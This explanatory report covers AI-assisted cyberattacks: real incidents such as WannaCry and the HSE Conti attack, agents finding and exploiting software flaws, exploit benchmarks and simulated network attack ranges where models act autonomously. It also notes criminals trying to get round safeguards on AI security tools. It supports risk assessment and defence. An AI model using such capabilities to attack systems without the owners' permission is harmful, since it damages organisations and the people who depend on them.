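# Cyber misuse of AI systems, and why cyber threats are prominent in international discussions of AI risk

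## What is a cyberattack, and where could AI help with one?

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter, spy on, steal from or disrupt a computer system without the owner's permission. Most attackers are criminals who want money. Others work for governments, mainly to gather intelligence. Skilled attacks have always depended on the few people who understand software well enough to find and use its weak points. Cyber misuse of AI means using AI models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do some or all of that work. In June 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre told network defenders in *Frontier AI* that the most advanced models could already discover flaws in software, and advised organisations to assume that intruders will get in. How much AI helps attackers depends on which parts of an attack are hard.

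### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend to allow. For example, a website has a vulnerability if it shows one customer's records to another. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and building a working exploit for it are separate tasks, and many vulnerabilities never get an exploit.

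Once a program's maintainers learn of a flaw, they can write a patch, a change to the software that removes it. A vulnerability they don't yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. Official definitions differ slightly. The US standards agency NIST uses the term for previously unknown flaws, while the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), uses it for any flaw that has no fix available.

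A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. Until then the machine is still vulnerable, and arguably more at risk than before, because attackers can learn from the patch that there is a flaw to look for. The standard example is WannaCry, a piece of ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for unlocking them. WannaCry struck more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017. The UK's National Audit Office, in *Investigation* (2017), found that the health service's IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling hospitals to patch, but many had not done so. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, locked 34 of them out of their devices and caused an estimated 19,000 appointments to be cancelled. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that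 Microsoft still supported. The IT body could not make hospitals act on its alerts, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had.

Patching has not become quicker since. The telecoms company Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025, for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers already use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Part of the reason is that the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. Exploiting a vulnerability was also the most common way into a network, at 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the report. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI flaw-finding,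 so the backlog already existed when that surge began.

*M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, put the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available (Kutscher, 2026). New Zealand's NCSC and its partners found that attackers were also still successfully exploiting vulnerabilities up to two years after their public disclosure.

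### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps from choosing a target to reaching the attacker's goal. Standard versions of the chain divide the steps differently but share the same outline. The attacker picks a target and learns about it, gets in somewhere, spreads from there to more machines and more powerful accounts (defenders call the spread between machines "lateral movement"), and finally steals, encrypts or destroys something. Stopping the attacker at any one step can be enough to end the attack.

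The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) is unusually well documented because the HSE's board commissioned the consultancy PwC to reconstruct it and published the report. The HSE runs the country's public health services and has about 70,000 devices at some 4,000 locations. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the attack began with a deceptive email on 16 March. Two days later a member of staff opened the attached spreadsheet, which put malicious software on one workstation. Little visible happened for the next seven weeks. On 7 May the attackers first took over HSE servers, and within five days they had also entered the systems of seven hospitals. They spent 12 and 13 May browsing folders and opening files. At 1 a.m. on 14 May they launched the ransomware, a program called Conti, and before 3 a.m. hospitals were reporting that their systems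 had stopped working.

The HSE switched off its entire network to contain the damage. Staff went back to pen and paper, and five centres stopped radiotherapy for days. A 2022 report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, *Financial impact of cyber security attack*, records a ransom demand of almost $20 million and direct costs of €51 million in 2021 alone. The HSE did not pay the ransom, but the gang released the decryption key anyway. Even with the key, the HSE needed until 21 September to recover all its servers.

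PwC concluded that the attackers used "relatively well-known techniques and software", and that a more sophisticated group might have gathered intelligence in advance and done far more clinical harm. There were several chances to stop them. One hospital noticed malicious activity on 10 May, another sent the HSE a warning on the 12th, and on the 13th the HSE's antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. The HSE did not open an investigation. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin and the Department of Health, facing the same intruders, did act on their alerts and kept the ransomware from spreading through their networks. They had time to do this because the attack was slow, and an attacker who went through the same steps in an afternoon would have left them much less.

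WannaCry spread by itself, which is how it reached 100 countries in a day. But it could not adapt, and it stopped locking devices that same evening when a researcher activated a "kill switch" in its code. The Comptroller and Auditor General described Conti as "human operated". People decided which server to try next, so they could adjust the attack to what they found, but it could move only as fast as they worked and only where they were working. The worry about AI is that software might become able to spread as widely as WannaCry while choosing its next steps with something like the Conti gang's judgement.

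### Where skilled labour has been the limit

Some steps of a cyberattack need much more skill than others. In January 2024, when AI models were far weaker, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* estimated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage over the next two years. Its forecasts have expired, but it is still useful for showing which stages required expertise at the time. The NCSC expected novices to gain most in writing deceptive messages and researching targets. Finding new vulnerabilities, developing exploits and moving through a network (lateral movement) still relied on human experts, so any help from AI there would go to people who were already capable, and the NCSC expected novices to gain nothing in lateral movement.

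Criminals got around the shortage by specialising. Initial access brokers break in and sell the access to ransomware groups, which carry out the rest of the attack. In the cases Kutscher describes, the median time between the first break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during its own intrusion. In 30% of ransomware operations, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise by someone else, double the share of the year before.

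A model that helps someone gain initial access to a network may add little to what that person could already buy, whereas one that can find new zero-days or work through an unfamiliar network replaces labour that is still scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, recommends this reasoning to AI developers in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It advises them to look for the bottlenecks in an attack and concentrate on keeping their models from removing them.

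Attackers already ask AI for help at every stage of an attack. Verizon's analysts examined data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on 793 malicious actors the company had taken action against. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the median actor had sought AI help with 15 distinct attack techniques, and some with 40 or more. One company caught all of these actors, so they may not be typical, and asking for help with a technique doesn't mean they succeeded in using it.

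### Who the attackers are

Organised criminals are the largest group of attackers, and they are limited by which attacks are profitable. In healthcare, Verizon found a financial motive in 99% of breaches. But 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment among those who did was about $140,000, which has to cover the gang's access, tools and weeks of skilled work. Many possible victims are therefore not worth attacking, but some would be if the labour became cheap.

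State intelligence services have money and expertise, and usually more patience. Their main risk is discovery. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days between break-in and detection across all of Mandiant's cases but 122 days in espionage cases, and one family of spying tools stayed in place for nearly 400 days. States care about some targets much more than others. According to Verizon, espionage was a motive in 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing, but only 2% in healthcare.

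Activists who break into systems for a cause ("hacktivists"), hackers for hire and lone opportunists make up the rest. The NCSC groups them together as having novice skills and limited resources. They have targets, and some want to do damage, but a lack of know-how has mostly held them back. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on this group. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the policies generally contain little about highly skilled state groups, although these may be able to do the greatest harm. It also leaves open whether to worry more about many slightly improved novices or about one actor who becomes able to mount a very large attack, which affects which kinds of AI help matter most.

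### Models, agents and safeguards

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted until the model can continue a text sensibly. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Each token takes computing time and costs money, so a cap on how many tokens the model may use, called a token budget, limits how much work it can do on a task.

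A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools and set to work over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. The move from chatbots to agents matters a lot for cyberattacks because an attack consists largely of trying something, reading the result and trying something else.

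A developer's ability to stop misuse also depends on who controls the model's weights. People can use a closed-weight model only through its developer or a licensed provider, who can monitor their requests and cut off their access. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many different models, showing that open-weight models made up about a third of all token use on the service in late 2025.

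Safeguards are measures developers take against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and limiting who gets access. Most of these work only while the developer controls how users reach the model. An open-weight model keeps its trained refusals when it is downloaded, but anyone with a copy can change them.

### Uplift and autonomy

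AI could add to the harm from cyberattacks through uplift and autonomy. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with other available means, such as search engines, published tools and hired help. Autonomy is how much of an attack the model completes without human direction. In the HSE case, uplift would have meant a gang member asking a model for advice whenever the intrusion stalled. With full autonomy, the gang would have given an agent the name of the health service and returned later to negotiate the ransom. In both cases a person decides to attack, and autonomy in this sense does not imply that the model has aims of its own.

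It is useful to distinguish AI that assists an attacker from AI that attacks on its own, because the two have different limits. Even with a good AI assistant, a person needs sleep and can attend to only so many victims. An autonomous system could "operate continuously and simultaneously across multiple targets", according to the Frontier Model Forum. The companies' safety policies have largely converged on these two dangers. Most set one threshold for significant help to non-experts and another for attacks that run from start to finish without human intervention.

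Uplift and autonomy also require different tests. Liu and colleagues measure uplift with capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles that a model solves by extracting a hidden string of text from a target system. To measure autonomy, they have agents attempt complete attacks in realistic simulated environments. The puzzles measure uplift imperfectly because they test what the model can do alone. Measuring how much a model helps a person requires experiments with human participants. An agent that needs no direction would also give a novice the greatest possible uplift, because the novice would only have to choose a victim.

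### The dual-use problem

Almost everything described so far is also ordinary defensive work. Someone who maintains a program wants to find its flaws before an intruder does, and will often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real and deserves attention. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. Nearly all abilities in computer security are dual use, meaning they serve both attack and defence.

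AI developers can't easily tell whether a request to find the flaw in a piece of code comes from its maintainer or an intruder. The two differ in permission and intent, which the code doesn't show. With open-source software, which anyone may read, both may even submit the same file. A model that refused every such request would fail maintainers, while one that always agreed would also help intruders. Governments are now encouraging maintainers to use AI for this work, and New Zealand's NCSC publishes advice for organisations on scanning their own code with it. Intruders can also misuse tools built for defenders. In 2025 the NCSC expected skilled criminals to try to get around the safeguards on commercial AI penetration-testing products as well as those on the models themselves.

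Even purely defensive use of AI creates risks. In May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as people use AI to find flaws that have been in software for years (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*). Attackers can study each patch to learn what flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on machines that have not installed the update.

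## How do AI systems find and exploit flaws in software?

Programmers were automating the search for vulnerabilities long before language models could help. Their main technique, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzzer testing a video player might generate millions of slightly broken video files and try to play them. Fuzzing works without any understanding of the code and has found many flaws, but it can easily miss one that appears only under an odd combination of conditions. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an example in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video inside many other products. Automated tools had run one faulty line of its code five million times without catching the problem, because the line failed only on a kind of video frame that ordinary files never contain. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the 16-year-old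 flaw in 2026.

### Guessing and checking

A language model can look for software flaws by reading the code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. An agent gets a copy of the program on a machine cut off from the internet. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check, repeating these steps until it can demonstrate a flaw or report that it found none. Many copies of the model work on different files at once, and a final copy filters out reports that are wrong or trivial.

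Running the program matters as much as reading it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Pujar, Pearce and colleagues, December 2023) tested eight leading models on 228 coding scenarios. The models' answers varied from one attempt to the next, their reasoning was often wrong, and they did poorly on realistic code. Models have improved a lot since then, and an agent that can run the program can also test its guesses and discard the wrong ones, losing only some computing time.

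The check is especially clear for memory errors. Programmers write much of the most important software in languages that let a program read or write outside the part of memory it is supposed to use, and standard tools reliably detect when this happens. Carlini and colleagues focused on these errors partly for that reason. When Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bug reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, every one described a real bug.

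Many other flaws cause no crash. A website that shows one customer's records to another keeps running normally, so an agent has to work out from the program's purpose that something is wrong. Most of the flaws Anthropic has described in detail are memory errors, so they are weaker evidence of what models can do with flaws that cause no crash.

### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

The first public success came from Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team that searches for zero-day flaws. Google Project Zero (2024) gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related mistakes the developers had not fixed. This gave the agent a specific starting point, and the team knew that attackers often find new flaws near old ones.

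The agent ran on Google's general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Pro and began with a vague suspicion. Its first test failed because it needed a component that wasn't installed. The agent searched the code for a substitute, built a new test, and crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. It explained the cause clearly only after the crash. The SQLite developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, in early October 2024, before it reached any official release.

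Google's researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because the fuzzer they used is poorly suited to SQLite, which rejects most random input as ungrammatical. The usual fuzzing set-ups for SQLite had missed the flaw because one left out the relevant component and another contained an older version of it. The team thought a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

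In July 2025 Google announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which only attackers had known about and were about to use. Google's threat-intelligence staff had supplied the lead. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was the agent's work, because Google refused to give technical details to the trade publication SecurityWeek. It is unclear what the staff had told Big Sleep and how Google knew that an attack was coming.

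Other models made progress over the same period. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank analysis, describes sophisticated security skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and at first gave it only to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues report that it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

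The oldest flaw Anthropic describes let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. Anthropic ran its agent on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

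Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published these results, so it withheld nearly all the details. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. In April, contractors who checked 198 reports had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The samples may differ, but the larger one suggests that the model overrates many of its findings.

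It is also hard to say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws than earlier models. While testing it, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Anthropic was also offering its partners and other participants up to $100 million in free usage, so people were suddenly searching much more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers it possible in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on running them.

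The best evidence for this comes from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and in judging which flaws matter. The claim about judging flaws is slightly at odds with the 62.4% figure, although a model can overrate flaws and still do so less than its predecessors.

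### From a crash to a working exploit

The improvement in writing exploits is much clearer. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the small programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The exploits targeted the engine running on its own, which is easier than attacking the whole browser.

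A second experiment started from about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause. Opus 4.6 caused many simple crashes and one of moderate severity. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. It also found a serious flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit.

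A crash shows only that a program went wrong. An exploit has to make the program go wrong in a way the attacker controls, and modern software has several layers of defence against that. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, objected that many earlier tests of AI models counted a crash as a success and so skipped the hard part. Their benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, Edge and many other products. For each flaw the agent gets a short description, the vulnerable code and the patch. The benchmark then records how far up a ladder the agent climbs:

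1. It reaches the flawed code.
2. It triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program.
3. It gains controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage from such flaws.
4. It gets out of the sandbox and can read or change memory elsewhere in the program.
5. It takes control of the program and runs arbitrary code, meaning any instructions the attacker chooses.

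In a browser, the last step is roughly equivalent to taking over a tab. Software grades each of the ladder's 16 capabilities separately. To test whether an agent can read protected memory, for example, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the agent's code returns it.

Lee and Brumley published their first results in May 2026. The eight publicly available models they tested could routinely reach the flawed code and cause crashes. Only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ran arbitrary code, on a single flaw and with the help of OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 flaws without such help. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 21 because it includes runs in which the test software signalled to the model when to continue and when to finish.

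Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the benchmark in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the most capable models ran arbitrary code on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never did. Kimi K3 still scored 32% because the overall score gives credit for steps short of running arbitrary code.

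All of these flaws already had patches, but *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to publicly known flaws on machines not yet updated.

### A perfect score and a fresh test

Less than four months after ExploitBench was published, an AI model achieved a perfect score on it. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% with its safeguards switched off, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model for security work.

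In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI did not want to rely on this result because the models might have been trained on text about the test's questions, a problem called contamination. People publish exploits and discussions of well-known flaws, so a model may partly be remembering answers. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws from the previous three months, spread across 13 releases of Chrome. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and Sol scored 5.5%.

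Memorisation does not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The public test consists of flaws that researchers know or strongly suspect can lead to arbitrary code execution. OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may not, in which case nobody could score 100%. The new test also covers official releases of Chrome, not just V8. There is evidence that models did more than remember even on the public test. In one case, Mythos Preview built a reliable exploit for a flaw whose published exploits worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, who had privately discussed the same plan with another researcher before the two dismissed it as too complex.

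Sol's drop from 78.5% to 5.5% is even harder to interpret. The public test gives partial credit, while the new one counts only arbitrary code execution. This makes no difference to Astra, which had achieved arbitrary code execution every time on the public test, but Sol's 78.5% may include many partial successes. Sol also repeatedly hit the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and OpenAI reports that it scored 11.5% with fewer limits.

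The gap between the two models is more informative than either model's drop. Astra's score was about a quarter higher than Sol's on the public test, but on the recent flaws Astra succeeded more than three times as often, even using the higher figure for Sol. A benchmark stops being useful when the best models score close to the maximum, because a better model can't score much higher than the others. Epoch AI had already seen this with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which scored about the same on several older tests but very differently on harder ones.

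Low scores also need careful interpretation. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in several kinds of software, but the highest achievable score may be well below 100%. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws can lead to arbitrary code execution in the test's default setting. The ability to find flaws is even harder to measure. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve.

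Discoveries in real software partly avoid these problems, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. OpenAI gave Astra the task of exploiting the 20 recent known flaws, but during the test the model found two zero-days and combined them in one exploit. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file that Astra had prepared, the exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can do this kind of work across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

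### Tests on current software and devices

Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems, worked with OpenAI to compare Astra with Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. FrontierCyber gives the model a goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws. The model may need to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one. CyScenarioBench tests attacks with many stages that require the model to plan and recover from failed steps. The Atomic Challenges are shorter, narrowly scoped tasks.

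| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions and seem fairly rough, since Sol did about equally well on easy and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Both models did well on many of the short tasks, so most of Astra's improvement was on the longer and more realistic ones. However, Astra barely improved at evasion. If that holds outside the tests, it matters most for spies, who need to stay hidden after they break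 in.

Irregular describes three of the zero-days that Astra found. One let Astra run commands on a server through a widely used database system. Another let it run code through a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get any further. The third was on an up-to-date phone, where an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. Exploiting this permissions mistake did not require a crash, and Astra could check its guesses because the challenge had a definite goal. Guessing and checking can therefore find flaws other than memory errors, at least when someone specifies what counts as success.

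Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of the browser and operating system. The test set-ups may explain the difference, because experts led OpenAI's assessments, whereas Irregular gave the model a goal and checked whether the model achieved it. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently.

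### A by-product of learning to code

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities, according to Carlini and colleagues. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported a similar pattern in Astra, which showed significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity in the same round of tests while still in development.

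This explanation is plausible because finding a vulnerability is much like ordinary debugging. A programmer fixing a crash reads unfamiliar code, guesses the cause, reproduces the failure and tests the guess. Big Sleep's agent followed much the same steps with SQLite. Training a model to be better at debugging will probably also make it better at finding vulnerabilities, even if the developer doesn't intend that.

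But the link isn't exact, and the claim that nobody trained for the skill comes from the company that built the model. In OpenAI's published comparisons, Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, beat Sol on every coding test with scores for both but did worse on every security test they share. The difference was largest on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks and Opus 5 solved 12.5%. Refusals might explain some of the gap. Security skill may also depend more on what a developer chooses to train for than the by-product explanation suggests.

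If the explanation is broadly right, developers can't simply leave the skill out. If they removed writing about security from the training data, the model would probably lose some specialised knowledge, but it could still read code, make a guess and test it. Taking away those abilities would make it worse at programming and at repairing flaws. Carlini and colleagues note that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. A company that only wants to sell a better coding assistant may therefore end up with a model that is good at finding flaws.

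A model's ability to write exploits might be easier to separate from its other skills than its ability to find flaws. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities but almost never produced a working exploit on its own. However, that gap didn't come from any announced effort to create it, and it closed two months later with Mythos Preview. Removing the ability to write exploits would also make models less useful to defenders. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is so good at writing exploits.

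OpenAI kept the skill in Astra and restricted its use. The version released in September reviewed code and wrote patches but refused to create even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for defenders over the following weeks, which was possible only because the model still had the skill.

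## Can an AI system carry out a whole attack without human help?

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine, and a whole attack takes many more steps. In the attack on Ireland's health service, the intruders controlled a workstation two days after sending their email but took another eight weeks to reach the servers and lock them. Since April 2026, AI models have completed the steps that follow the first break-in on simulated company networks without human help, in one case in just over five hours. Nobody was defending those networks, so the tests don't show how the models would do against an organisation whose staff were watching.

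### Why puzzles are weak evidence

AISI began testing models' hacking skills in 2023 by asking them questions in a chat, and then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

But solving a puzzle takes much less planning than attacking a company network. The solver knows that there is a flaw, roughly where it is, and that finding the hidden string ends the task. In a company network, most machines have no useful weakness. A password found on one machine may not be useful until the attacker has reached several others, and the attacker has to judge when to give up on a route.

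Mistakes also add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If every mistake ended the attack, the model would finish only 19% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish 72%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this calculation is very rough, but it shows how a model can do very well on puzzles and still rarely complete an attack. A small gain in reliability can also greatly increase the number of completed attacks.

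AISI's results show that a model can reliably solve difficult individual tasks and still fail to complete a whole attack. AISI's set of shorter tasks includes six that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a small token budget. With a much larger budget, it still failed to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network in four of ten attempts.

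That simulation is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a person or model must link many steps into a full attack. The company is fictional, but the agent has to explore its machines, run commands on them and respond to the results.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The attacker starts with access to the network, and AISI built in a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal. A second range, Cooling Tower, covers operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery in places like factories and power stations.

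*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises findings the NCSC published in March 2026 on how far models got in a simulated attack of this kind on a company. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress. By early 2026 the best one completed more than half of the attack, but no public model finished it. A full attempt cost about £65. The models did much worse at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and at operations that involved managing several processes at once.

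The NCSC also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect because they were noisy, meaning that they left many traces, such as long runs of failed logins. This helps defenders, but only if they monitor their systems for such traces.

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones a few weeks later, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

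AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at first, according to the news site gentic.news, and AISI later reported 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, GPT-5.5's extra success means almost nothing, and even Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, because no model had finished that range before. By July, in the joint British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the best closed-weight models were finishing The Last Ones in six or seven attempts out of ten and reaching step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished it once in ten. The range was becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

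Even a success rate of 3 in 10 would be useful to a criminal, who can try many victims if each attempt costs little. Repeated attempts on one victim would be riskier, since each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice. The success rate also depends on how much the attacker spends on tokens. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the cap.

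### Objections to the early results

The Last Ones range had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. Models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" after someone had gained access to the network.

Another reason for caution is that The Last Ones has a built-in route through the network. A real network may not have one, so an agent that keeps looking may be wasting its time. A model might also do well on the test because it is good at recognising the sort of weakness a test designer would leave.

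Woodward and Rogoyski noted that the AI-driven campaigns known when they wrote had used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They concluded that AI makes it easier to exploit existing gaps on a large scale but does not yet get attackers into organisations with sound basic security. If they are right, an organisation can protect itself from most AI-driven attacks with measures it should be taking anyway.

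### An independent test with some defences

The results above come mostly from government testers, whose ranges outsiders can't inspect. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative that they built at Fudan University in Shanghai and published for anyone to use. Its eight ranges have 156 machines in total, so each is about the size of The Last Ones. Of those machines, 113 are not part of the attack route. Some ranges also have defences, including antivirus software, honeypots (fake targets meant to attract intruders) and an AI agent that plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity.

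The researchers tested six AI systems. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. Claude Opus 4.7 came next with 15.0%, not counting 12 attempts in which it refused to continue. With specific hints about the weaknesses, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3%.

A separate part of the benchmark tests breaking in from outside. It contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and GPT-5.5 found and exploited an average of 16.1% of the flaws. An intruder doesn't need to find every flaw, though, and over three attempts GPT-5.5 exploited at least one in 12 of the 15 applications. Not every exploited flaw would have let an attacker into the network behind the application, so GPT-5.5 would have gained entry through fewer than 12.

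The agents failed in ways that puzzles can't reveal. They spent a lot of effort on machines that had no weakness. In one range, they took over the company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have let them continue. Liu and colleagues then tried an agent designed for penetration testing on the tasks that no agent had completed, and it failed in the same way. Results also varied a lot between attempts. In one attempt on a machine, GPT-5.5 tried a standard attack tool, which did not work, and got no further. In another attempt on the same machine, GPT-5.5 wrote its own exploit and took it over.

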